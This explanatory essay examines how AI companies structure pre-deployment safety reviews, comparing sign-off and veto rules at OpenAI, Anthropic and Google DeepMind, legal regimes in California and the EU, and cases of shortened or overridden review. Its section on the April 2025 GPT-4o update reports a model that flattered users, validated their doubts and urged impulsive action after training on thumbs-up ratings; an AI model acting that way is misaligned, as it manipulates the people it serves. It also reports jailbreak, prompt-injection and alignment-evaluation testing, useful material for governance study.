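# Pre-deployment AI safety review: how to keep parallel sign-offs from becoming serial vetoes

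## What a release sign-off is and how it becomes a veto

A pre-deployment safety review is the set of checks an AI company runs on a new model before releasing it to the public. The most important reviews are of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. Lawyers, security engineers, safety researchers and, increasingly, government testers each examine the model in their own field. The company asks each of them for a sign-off, which is a named reviewer's recorded statement that the release may go ahead as far as that reviewer's subject is concerned.

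A security engineer who signs off is stating that security is no reason to hold the model back, not that the company should release it. The release decision belongs to the accountable decision-maker, the one named person or body that makes it and answers for it. A sign-off becomes a problem when it works as a veto, which is the power to stop a release by refusing or not answering, whatever the other reviewers say. The most disruptive form is the serial veto, which a reviewer exercises after the other reviews are done, so that the process stops, lengthens or starts again.

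### From finished training to release

Safety review begins before a model has finished training, so reviewers work on something that keeps changing. A developer first trains the model on a very large body of text and other data, then shapes its behavior in post-training. Along the way, engineers save copies of the model, called snapshots or checkpoints. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes how evaluators test several snapshots during training, then make the final risk judgment on the release candidate, the snapshot the company intends to ship.

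OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026, went through two checkpoints. The first came before internal use, in which staff use a new model as a coding agent with access to real systems before any customer sees it. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, had argued in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that checks timed to a public launch work for cars and toys, which mainly endanger the buyer, but are not enough for AI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation, which tested whether Astra models stayed within their instructions and permissions and which they had to pass before internal use. OpenAI then restricted use for a period before giving more staff access. In February, Anthropic had similarly held a 24-hour alignment review before opening an early version of Claude Mythos Preview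 to wide internal use.

The later gate was public release. OpenAI's testers concluded that Astra was the company's first model to meet its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Under OpenAI's rules, a model that meets this threshold needs stronger safeguards during development and before release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks while engineers strengthened and tested those safeguards. They trained Astra to refuse more harmful requests, added monitoring that can stop a task midway, and limited access to its most advanced cybersecurity functions. On September 1 the company announced that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm",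 and two days later it released the model with a system card, the public document that sets out a model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI revised the card after release, correcting on September 22 some health scores that a misconfigured test had distorted.

### What each reviewer examines

Safety reviewers want to know how people could misuse the model and what it might do without being asked. They draw on automated tests, on red-teaming, in which experts try to get harmful results out of the model, and on uplift trials, which measure how much further people get on a dangerous task with the model's help. The results often need interpretation. In red-teaming of Mythos 5.1, biology experts scored the model's help from 0 to 4. The median was 2, meaning specific, actionable information that saves an expert meaningful time. A reviewer who is not satisfied with the results can ask for more training,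 more filters or narrower access. Anthropic chose a filter for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the product sends certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to an older, less capable model. OpenAI focused more on training. In its tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

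Security reviewers worry about theft and hijacking. Anyone who copies a model's weights, the numbers that make it up, can run it without the developer's safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared twelve companies' published policies and found commitments on weight security in eleven. To sign off, a security reviewer needs to see who can access the weights, how well the training machines are isolated, and how well the model resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model will read. In OpenAI's automated prompt injection tests, the share of attacks the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79% with Astra. Security staff can also ask for changes unrelated to the model's answers. For Astra, OpenAI encrypted the checkpoints, tightened access to them, and paused noncompliant internal work until it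 complied.

Legal reviewers check the release against statutes and the company's own promises, some of which are now legally binding. California's Senate Bill 53 requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a lawyer now has to know whether the safety team did what the framework says. In Europe the main text is the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025), a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, a company that signs the Code must submit a Model Report before release, documenting the risks, the mitigations and any external evaluations. In the assessment behind the report, as the law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes it, the company rates each risk against tiers it fixed in advance and allows a safety margin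 for gaps in the tests and for the chance that someone gets around the safeguards. The lawyer therefore relies largely on evidence that other people produced, written up in a form that a regulator can use. The changes she can ask for are mostly to the wording of public claims, the terms of use and the list of launch countries, rather than to the model itself.

A government reviewer could have broader powers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that regulators be able to require more tests, more safeguards or more post-training on different data. More post-training would produce a new version of the model, so every other reviewer would have to decide whether an earlier sign-off still applied.

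### Timing and decision rule

Complaints about approvals tend to run two questions together: when the reviewers work, and how their answers combine into a decision.

The first is timing. In a parallel review, several reviewers work on the same version of the model at the same time. In a serial review, each starts only when the one before has finished. If safety needs ten working days, security five and legal five, the review takes twenty working days in series and ten in parallel.

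The decision rule is a separate choice. Suppose that in a parallel review, the safety and legal reviewers approve a release but the security reviewer refuses. Under a unanimity rule, the release stops. Under majority rule, it goes ahead two to one, which is a strange result because legal approval doesn't make the servers any safer. If one person decides, that person hears the objection and either holds the model back or releases it with the objection on record. In this last arrangement the review is advisory, meaning the decision-maker must consider the reviewers' findings but may override them.

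The security reviewer's power varied between versions of the story, although the timing stayed the same. Parallel review under a unanimity rule gives every participant a veto, and each added approver raises the odds that somebody uses one. A serial review in which every opinion is advisory can be painfully slow even though nobody can block anything. So moving a company's reviews into the same fortnight may not change anyone's powers.

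In practice, companies mix these rules. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic's subject experts wrote up their findings, and one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, determined how the model changed the company's risk assessment. At Amazon, senior leadership reviews the safeguards report as part of a "go/no-go decision", according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). OpenAI's blocking evaluation is also a veto, but it depends on a test result instead of a sign-off.

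### How parallel reviews turn serial

Even a company that schedules its reviews side by side can find them happening one after another.

One cause is that some reviewers have to wait for others' results. Suppose all three reviewers start on a Monday. The lawyer's draft of the Model Report for the EU has no test results yet, because the safety team will not finish until the end of the following week. She can read the terms of use in the meantime, but she cannot sign. The reviews are scheduled in parallel, but in practice the legal review starts when the safety review ends. European rules make this hard to avoid, since the full risk assessment comes immediately before release and the report has to contain it. However, the law firm Kennedys notes that the Code also calls for lighter evaluations at trigger points throughout a model's life, and a lawyer could draft most of the report from those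 interim results.

Changing the model after a sign-off causes a different problem. For example, security and legal sign off on Wednesday. On Thursday a safety reviewer finds that the model helps too readily with one kind of attack and asks for more refusal training, which produces a new snapshot by Monday. The security team ran its prompt-injection tests on the old snapshot, so there is good reason to doubt that its sign-off still holds. An AI governance expert quoted by Fortune in 2025 warned that fine-tuned versions of a model can behave very differently from the original. But if every change cancels every sign-off, the reviewers can end up repeating their reviews indefinitely, because a fix for one of them gives the others a new model to review.

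Developers already settle this by judgment, some more carefully than others. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) states that the company ran all the reported evaluations on a "near-final release checkpoint", so the tested version was not quite the released one. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* compares the model with its predecessor on automated safety tests and concludes that the results are consistent with the predecessor's assessment. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's biology red-teamers generally worked with an earlier snapshot that lacked the usual refusals, which would have hidden some of what the model can do. Anthropic then ran its automated tests for the most serious biological risks on the final version. Its approach is the easiest to defend because expert panels are slow and hard to reconvene, whereas a team can rerun an automated test on each new snapshot and call the experts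 back only if the results change.

A reviewer's silence can also block a release. For example, safety and security may have signed while the lawyer handling the one remaining question is busy with a lawsuit and has no deadline. She has not objected, and perhaps she has no objection, but the release waits. In some ways this is worse than a refusal, because a refusal comes with reasons that somebody can answer or take to a superior. The company lacks a default on silence, a rule for what happens if a reviewer has not answered by the deadline. Without one, the release waits by default, even though nobody chose that rule. But if silence counts as consent, a model can be released without anyone having read the file.

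These causes make each other worse. A late safety change reopens the legal review, and the lawyer's second review, unlike her first, has no deadline.

### Three aims that pull against each other

Thoroughness matters, which makes it hard to speed all this up by taking power away from reviewers. Late in the evaluation of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff discovered oversights that had put them at risk of underestimating the model's capabilities and of placing too much trust in their monitoring of its reasoning. A shorter review might well have ended before anyone noticed them.

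Accountability matters because the evidence is rarely enough to settle the question. Anthropic acknowledged in the same document that its capability assessments rely increasingly on subjective judgment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was blunter about the company's risk assessments: "A bunch of data is gathered, and then we vibe." He thought most of the resulting decisions were good but disputed the one on whether the model had crossed the threshold for automating research. Someone has to be accountable for such judgments, and six signatures on a form can leave nobody accountable, since each signatory answered only for a part. Outsiders have little chance of working out afterwards who was responsible, at least for models that a company uses only internally. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that far less is known about how developers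 make decisions about those models than about their public releases.

Adding reviewers makes it more likely that someone will catch a problem, but it also slows the release and spreads responsibility. A single decision-maker is faster and easier to hold accountable, but can dismiss an important warning.

The third aim is speed, and the reasons for it are not only commercial. People learn to avoid a review that takes too long, by describing a new model as a minor update or arguing that the procedure does not cover it. In 2025 OpenAI issued no technical safety report for GPT-4.1, saying that it was "not a frontier model". That description may have been fair, but it shows that whether a report is issued can depend on how a model is classified. A more honest way to save time is to launch with safeguards that are broader than necessary and narrow them later. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios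 that the company was being "deliberately more conservative" with Fable 5, which hindered some legitimate scientific and security work, and OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends. In both cases users have more requests blocked, but reviewers do not have to wait for a perfect filter.

The pressure on reviewers has grown quickly. In July 2026 Google was aiming to release models "almost at a monthly cadence" (9to5Google, 2026), and by early September it had released four Gemini Flash models in 106 days (Fortune, 2026). The Fortune article also reported that Google had still not released a flagship model promised for June, and quoted Meta's AI chief taunting, "gemini who?" On November 18 Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence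 with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026), which means a little over two weeks between launches. The twenty-day serial review imagined above would take four weeks, so a company on Google's schedule would have the next model waiting well before the last reviewer had signed off on the first.

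## Who decides on a release inside the AI labs

A company that releases a model every few weeks has to decide in advance who can hold back a release and who can only advise against it. The best public evidence of how companies divide this authority is in the catastrophic-risk policies that AI developers publish. METR compared twelve of these policies in December 2025 and found accountability provisions in all of them. Nine also included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development, but somebody still has to judge whether a condition applies. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since replaced the versions that METR compared.

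### OpenAI: a committee that cannot filibuster

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 15, 2025, covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research. In August 2026, according to TechSpot, the company was planning to revise it.

Before each release that the framework covers, OpenAI staff run automated tests and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from different parts of the company. The group judges whether the model has crossed a capability threshold. If the tests are inconclusive, it can ask for slower work such as expert red-teaming or laboratory studies. For a model over a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways severe harm could happen, the protections against each, and the remaining risk. The group can then recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the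 safeguards, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. It aims to keep its requests "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

All of this is advisory, and the CEO, or someone the CEO designates, makes the go/no-go decision and accepts whatever risk remains. Leadership can decide without the group's participation, because the group "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". This prevents a busy reviewer who never answers from holding up a release. But it also lets leadership go ahead without hearing the advice, and the framework does not require leadership to explain why.

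The group does have the final say on whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear. This makes it harder for a launch team to avoid review by calling a new model a minor update. But the group's independence is limited, because leadership chooses its chair and appoints its members to one-year terms.

OpenAI's board of directors sits above the CEO and can reverse a decision. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, but OpenAI does not commit to consulting it before a launch. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, within limits for sensitive information, so an engineer could find out that the CEO had overruled the group. The public has no right to request this summary, and although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major deployment decisions, it does not promise to publish the group's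 disagreement with them.

### Anthropic: two approvers, then the board

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and amended it four times by July. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, the first version committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, separates what the company plans to do from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but will not promise to follow alone. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. It still promises to delay in some situations, for example if it has a clear lead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But the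 policy now settles fewer decisions in advance and leaves more to the people who approve releases.

At Anthropic, subject experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues criticize it, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. Afterwards they send the report, their decision and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that helps choose the company's directors.

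Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on an unusual schedule, every three to six months, and each one covers all the models then in public use. A model launched between reports gets its own risk analysis if it is significantly more capable than those already analyzed, and the officer's duties include approving deployment decisions. This saves the company from repeating a full report for every small release, but it makes it harder to tell from the policy whether a particular launch needs the CEO's approval or only the officer's. There is also no rule for what happens if the two disagree over a report. Either could block it on paper, but the CEO would probably prevail in practice because the officer is a member of staff.

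At Anthropic, both the board and the Trust must approve the Risk Report if a major part of the case for going ahead is that the model adds little risk because rivals' models are already dangerous. The extra check is sensible because this argument is most tempting just after a competitor has launched. OpenAI also allows the argument. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival, and judges that overall risk will not meaningfully increase. Fortune (2025) reported that experts were split over the framework that introduced this change. Google DeepMind counts other companies' models among the factors in its ordinary assessment and requires no extra step.

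Anthropic also goes furthest in making disagreement public. It must get an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model capable of automating AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The Trust can request a review at other times, and it approves the reviewers. Reviewers receive the full report within a week after the board and the Trust do, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days, including any disagreement with the report's main claims. By then the executives have normally approved the report, so any criticism comes after the decision has taken effect.

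At least 200 Anthropic employees see the unredacted report. Until July, everyone with regular clearance saw it. Staff can report a breach of the policy anonymously, and a board member is among those who can receive reports about the Responsible Scaling Officer. A researcher who thinks the executives followed the procedure but made the wrong decision has no formal appeal, although Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

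### Google DeepMind and Amazon

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 17, 2026) comes closest to a binding review. Once a model reaches a capability level that the company tracks, the company can release it externally only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. At the most serious levels, the decision also requires a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the model is safe enough for its intended use.

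It is hard to tell who approves releases at Google DeepMind. The governance section of its Frontier Safety Framework is three sentences long and names no committee or officer. A newsletter analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, called the section thin and criticized the company's reliance on internal judgment. Google's February *Progress Report* (2026) says that Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum "approves model releases", but it does not list the forum's members or explain whether a senior executive can overrule them. The AGI Futures Council, a more senior body of Google managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet, makes recommendations on long-term questions but does not approve launches.

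Google DeepMind is more specific about when a changed model needs a new assessment. It fully assesses a new frontier model before the first external release. A later version needs another full assessment only if it has meaningful new capabilities that could undermine the reasons for accepting the risk. Lighter checks after post-training help the company decide whether it does. Under this rule, a round of refusal training that adds no capability would not trigger another full assessment, which removes one of the main ways parallel reviews become serial. A weakness of the rule is that the company itself decides which new capabilities are meaningful.

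Amazon's go/no-go decision, like OpenAI's, involves senior leadership. In the text that METR quoted, the team developing the model applies the safeguards once tests show that the model has crossed a threshold. METR found conditions for halting deployment in Amazon's policy but none for halting development. Meta, by contrast, committed to stop developing a model if it reached the company's critical threshold and staff could not reduce the risk.

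### The three laboratories compared

The force of advice can depend heavily on what happens when it is late or the decision-maker rejects it. The table compares the three leading laboratories' published procedures on those points.

| Company | Advisory or binding | Deadline | Default on silence | Appeal | Published record of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Advisory: the Safety Advisory Group recommends, the CEO or a designee decides | None; a fast track exists for urgent risks | Leadership may decide without the group | The board may reverse a decision; staff may raise concerns | None required; staff may request a summary of the recommendation |
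| Anthropic | Experts advise; approval by the CEO and Responsible Scaling Officer is binding, and sometimes the board and Trust must approve too | None for internal reviewers; 30 days requested of outside reviewers | No rule | No appeal on the merits; staff may report breaches | Outside reviewers publish disagreements; internal feedback goes to the board and Trust |
| Google DeepMind | Binding once a model reaches a tracked or critical level | None | No explicit rule, but release must wait for a finding of acceptable risk | "Escalation procedures", without details | None required |

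None of the three sets a deadline for its internal reviewers. At OpenAI this has little effect on the schedule, because a late recommendation cannot block anything. At Google DeepMind it could hold up a capable model indefinitely. An executive would probably intervene, but the framework does not specify which one or what they could do if the forum still refused to approve the model.

### Where legal and security approvals fit

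The frameworks are written around safety, and they say little about how a lawyer's or security engineer's answer joins the final decision.

OpenAI mostly treats security as evidence in the release decision. The Safeguards Report matches each route to severe harm with the security controls meant to block it, and the Safety Advisory Group judges those controls along with the other evidence. OpenAI's framework doesn't give the chief information security officer a separate sign-off on a release, though it calls for several people to approve changes to critical infrastructure, a stricter rule than the one for releasing a model. Google DeepMind recommends a security level for each critical capability, but it can proceed with a release below that level if it judges the existing security adequate, for instance because it matches that of comparable models. A security reviewer there could therefore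 report that a model falls short of the recommended level without stopping the release.

It is harder to say where legal approval fits. OpenAI wrote a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet California's and the EU's rules, and it defines danger differently from the Preparedness Framework. The governance document covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The Preparedness Framework covers thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If testers found a plausible route to a cyberattack that would kill 200 people, the lawyers would have to deal with it under the governance document, while the Safety Advisory Group could reasonably conclude that it fell below the Preparedness Framework's threshold for severe harm.

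The governance document calls for legal and compliance reviews of whether the company's risk management follows its rules, but it does not require a lawyer's approval for each launch. It mentions the general counsel and the chief information security officer by title only as people who may propose changes to the document. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer checks major contracts against the policy, and the company deals with legal requirements in separate documents. Google DeepMind mentions "legal, compliance, and safety reviews" in a single sentence.

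The labs may have good internal procedures for this. But a reviewer whose power nobody has defined can easily end up with more than anyone intended. OpenAI ruled out letting its safety committee block a release through delay, but left open whether its lawyers could do so.

### What California and the EU require

California and the EU's Code of Practice both require a developer to have its own written procedure, but neither requires the developer to get a government's approval before releasing a model.

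California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes the internal governance practices they use to ensure they carry out the framework. It must also explain how they review their risk assessments and safeguards when deciding to deploy a model. The law does not specify who makes that decision or require the company to name an individual, so a chief executive, a committee or a board could make it.

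The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, examined this approach in *Trust but Verify*, a report published on November 10, 2026, with Scott Singer as lead writer. The law leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and gives government bodies powers to check what they disclose. The report defends this as a way to gather evidence before choosing stricter rules, and calls the law a "critical first step" that should not be the last. It also notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. One of its thirteen authors has since joined Anthropic and a member of its advisory group has moved to OpenAI, which is relevant to its defense of a law that leaves so much to developers. OpenAI has called for changes to the law, including a duty to monitor models for serious incidents during training and evaluation.

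The law also gives companies an incentive to write vague frameworks, because they have to comply with whatever they publish. A framework that refers to "the appropriate governance function" is much harder to breach than one that promises a decision by a named officer within ten days. A company's lawyers would therefore have good reason to prefer the vaguer wording, even though it makes the company less accountable.

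The EU's Code covers the company's internal organization in more detail. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a sample text based largely on the Code, divides responsibility for risk among people who oversee it, own it, support its management and provide assurance that the controls work. In the Code's own example, a board committee or an independent body oversees risk, and the senior executive who supports and monitors risk management does not also run research or product development. The company itself decides whether the risk is acceptable, and it may proceed only if it is. The EU's AI Office receives the Model Report but does not have to approve it before release.

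METR's text also shows how often a company would have to make such judgments. It proposes lighter evaluations whenever effective training compute doubles, after each phase of post-training, and before new teams or tools get access to the model. At each point someone has to decide which safeguards apply. A board could not reasonably meet for every decision, so executives or their staff have to make most of them.

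In its governance document, OpenAI assigns legal responsibility to OpenAI OpCo LLC in California and OpenAI Ireland Limited in the EU. The Irish company's directors oversee risk for EU purposes. The document does not explain whether they can stop a European launch that OpenAI's CEO has approved, or when they would see the evidence. If they can stop it and are the last to see the evidence, they hold a serial veto.

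### Should executives have the final say?

The main argument for letting executives decide is that a release involves trade-offs that fall outside any single reviewer's job. A biosecurity expert answers for misuse, and has little reason to consider the scientists who would lose a useful tool if the model weren't released. Anthropic requires its Risk Reports to explain whether the benefits justify the risks, which is a judgment about the whole company and its effect on the world. Someone also has to settle conflicts between reviewers. If safety staff want outside experts to test a model and security staff want to keep it on isolated machines, a vote between them will not produce a good answer. An executive can choose between them, and the board can later ask that person to explain the choice.

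There is also a practical reason for the person who controls resources to accept the remaining risk. Safeguards require money and computing power. OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, warned in August that they would need a meaningful amount of compute, and according to TechSpot, estimates put monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. A safety committee can recommend committing these resources, but it cannot take capacity away from paying customers. Someone who both controls the resources and accepts the risk will find it harder to underfund the safety team and then blame it for a bad result.

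The objection is that the same executive also answers for revenue and is under pressure to keep up with competitors. Reviewers know this, and at OpenAI the leadership whose plans they assess also appoints them to the Safety Advisory Group. A member who hopes for another term has a reason to soften an unwelcome recommendation. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) found no assurance that OpenAI or Anthropic would give themselves enough time before releasing new models, and cited market pressure as one influence on how long they would wait. It also reported that OpenAI had recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems, its chief futurist and a former leader of its safety teams. These departures do not show that anyone was overruled, but they leave fewer experienced people in a position to contradict the CEO.

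Defenders of executive control can point out that executives sometimes choose to delay. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped some model training for two weeks in 2026, the first time it had paused any development over safety concerns. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called this a positive sign. She argued that what matters is whether laboratories give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to.

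The pause is weaker evidence for relying on executive judgment than it looks, because the Preparedness Framework had already committed OpenAI to stop once a model reached the Critical threshold. It mainly supports writing down the hardest decisions before a model is finished and the sales team is pressing for its release. Anthropic, by contrast, has given up its general commitment to pause. Its reason, that stopping alone may achieve little, is serious, but the change makes its safety depend more on the judgment of two people.

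Giving the final decision to the safety reviewers instead would not remove the conflict of interest, since they work for the same company and their pay may depend on its success. It would also give them a veto without responsibility for the consequences of delay. Directors and trustees are better placed to check an executive if they hear about a dispute in time. Under current policies, Anthropic's board and Trust usually learn of a decision after the executives have made it, and OpenAI's board committee is not guaranteed a review before launch. A board can order a company to withdraw a model from its servers, but it cannot undo what people have already done with the model. Sending the reviewers' recommendation to the directors and the CEO at the same time would leave the CEO in charge without adding time to the schedule.

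## Releases where review was shortened, overridden or automated

A company with a sensible approval procedure can still get around it by cutting the review to a few days, releasing a model despite reviewers' doubts, deciding that a product needs no review, or automating the review. If companies take these shortcuts because review takes too long, running reviews faster or in parallel should help. But if executives choose the launch date before reviewers have seen the model, they may respond to a faster review by allowing less time for it.

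### One week to test GPT-4o

The launch of GPT-4o on May 13, 2024 was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new Preparedness Framework. In July the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed the framework's evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. Before testing began, OpenAI had already invited staff to a launch party. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team felt pressed to hurry to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process."

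OpenAI partly disagreed. A member of its preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, said that a week was enough to complete the tests but acknowledged that the timing had been "squeezed". Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said that OpenAI "didn't cut corners on our safety process" and had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. Employees had expected the model to pass, but many were dismayed that the company seemed to be treating its new safety procedure as an afterthought.

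The launch date left the reviewers only a week. Slow review is very unlikely to have caused this, because they were about as ready as they could be. In the weeks before launch, the team rehearsed the tests so that it could start as soon as the model was ready, and it booked human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that there would be little time to analyze the results.

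A week may be long enough to run a fixed set of tests, but it leaves little time to follow up on an ambiguous result. If the committee had wanted another experiment, it would have had to ask the company's leaders to postpone a launch that staff were already preparing to celebrate. Reviewers in that position are likely to object only if they find something alarming.

In April, OpenAI's preparedness team agreed with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that if the tests turned up something alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This fallback was the best part of the arrangement, because reviewers could reject the new version without canceling the launch. Other companies with fixed launch dates could easily do the same, provided the older version is good enough to sell.

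Outside experts had much longer with the model. According to OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, more than 100 external red-teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them, had access for several months before deployment. But they worked with snapshots from different stages of training, so their findings could not replace tests of the final model. OpenAI published the results in its *GPT‑4o System Card* on August 8, 2024, 87 days after the launch. The card includes the rule that a model could be deployed only if its risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower.

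Afterwards, OpenAI promised to allow more time in future, and the preparedness team's representative described the mood as "Let's not do it again". Jan Leike, who had helped lead a team on the risks of far more advanced AI, resigned within days of the launch. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products."

### How long outside testers have had since then

Short reviews continued after GPT-4o. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, has the fullest public list of how long outside testers had access to models. Claude Opus 4.6 gathered the published figures, and miclchen then spot-checked and corrected them. The testers include METR, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Apollo Research and the biosecurity group SecureBio.

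| Model | Release | Outside tester | Published time |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days according to OpenAI, three weeks according to METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI and Apollo Research | Less than a week |
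| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI; CAISI | 3 working days; one week |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

The EU's Code of Practice considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most serious risks and evaluation methods. Only GPT-5's period comes close. METR received its first snapshot on July 10, 2025, four weeks before the release, and gave OpenAI preliminary results on August 1. Most of the other periods are about a quarter to a third as long as the Code recommends, and the periods did not steadily lengthen from 2024 to 2026.

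These cases may not be typical. Many models had outside testing for which nobody published a duration, and a company that allows no outside testing has no duration to report. But testers who had only a few days have good reason to mention it, because it limits what readers can conclude from their results. The two biases are in opposite directions, and nobody outside the companies can tell which is stronger.

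The numbers also measure different things. A tester who receives a model seven days before launch has less than seven days to test it, because the company needs the results before it decides whether to launch. Eight days may be enough to run an existing biology test but not to study whether a model hides its intentions. The figures also rarely cover all the testing of a model. Microsoft's red team, for example, spent several weeks on GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, though Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI and therefore not an independent tester.

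In May 2026, the US Commerce Department removed details of new AI testing agreements from its website, according to a Reuters report summarized in AI Law Wiki's *News May 11 2026* (2026). Under the agreements, CAISI would test models from Microsoft, Google and xAI before deployment.

The release of Claude Opus 4.6 is the closest parallel in 2026 to the GPT-4o episode. Apollo Research received one snapshot of the model on January 24 and another on January 26. It expected that developing the experiments it needed would take "a significant amount of time", and it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this in the system card and released the model on February 5. Apollo's review was advisory, so in effect the default was to go ahead without its assessment.

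The slowness of review was part of the problem here. Apollo would have had to develop new experiments, and rearranging the other reviews would not have made that possible in twelve days. Anthropic could wait for Apollo's opinion, release the model without it, or release the model more narrowly in the meantime. A company that wants this kind of evidence has to involve the tester well before there is a release candidate, so that the methods are ready in time. METR's month with GPT-5 suggests that companies can arrange this when they choose to.

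### The update that flattered users

In April 2025, OpenAI's reviewers had enough time to notice that something was wrong with a new version of GPT-4o, but the company released it anyway. The release was one of five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in about a year. The new version turned out to be sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, and many used it for personal advice.

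Much of the problem came from training. OpenAI trains a model partly by reinforcement learning, in which reward signals score the model's responses and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. People tend to like agreement, so this reward could favor flattery. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

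OpenAI then reviewed the model in four ways. Automated tests of its abilities and behavior generally looked good. Safety tests, which could block a launch, focused on people using the model to do harm. In an A/B test, which compares two versions by giving them to different groups, the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Finally, experienced staff talked to the model, a step OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Some indicated that its behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy.

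OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It launched the update, mainly because of positive signals from users, and later wrote that this "was the wrong call". OpenAI attributes the decision to "we" without naming the person who made it. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers.

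The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked because OpenAI had trained the model on users' thumbs-up ratings and then used similar ratings to judge whether it was ready. If users reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in the test too. The expert testers were the only reviewers likely to notice when a response that users enjoyed wasn't good for them, but they had no number to report and couldn't stop the launch.

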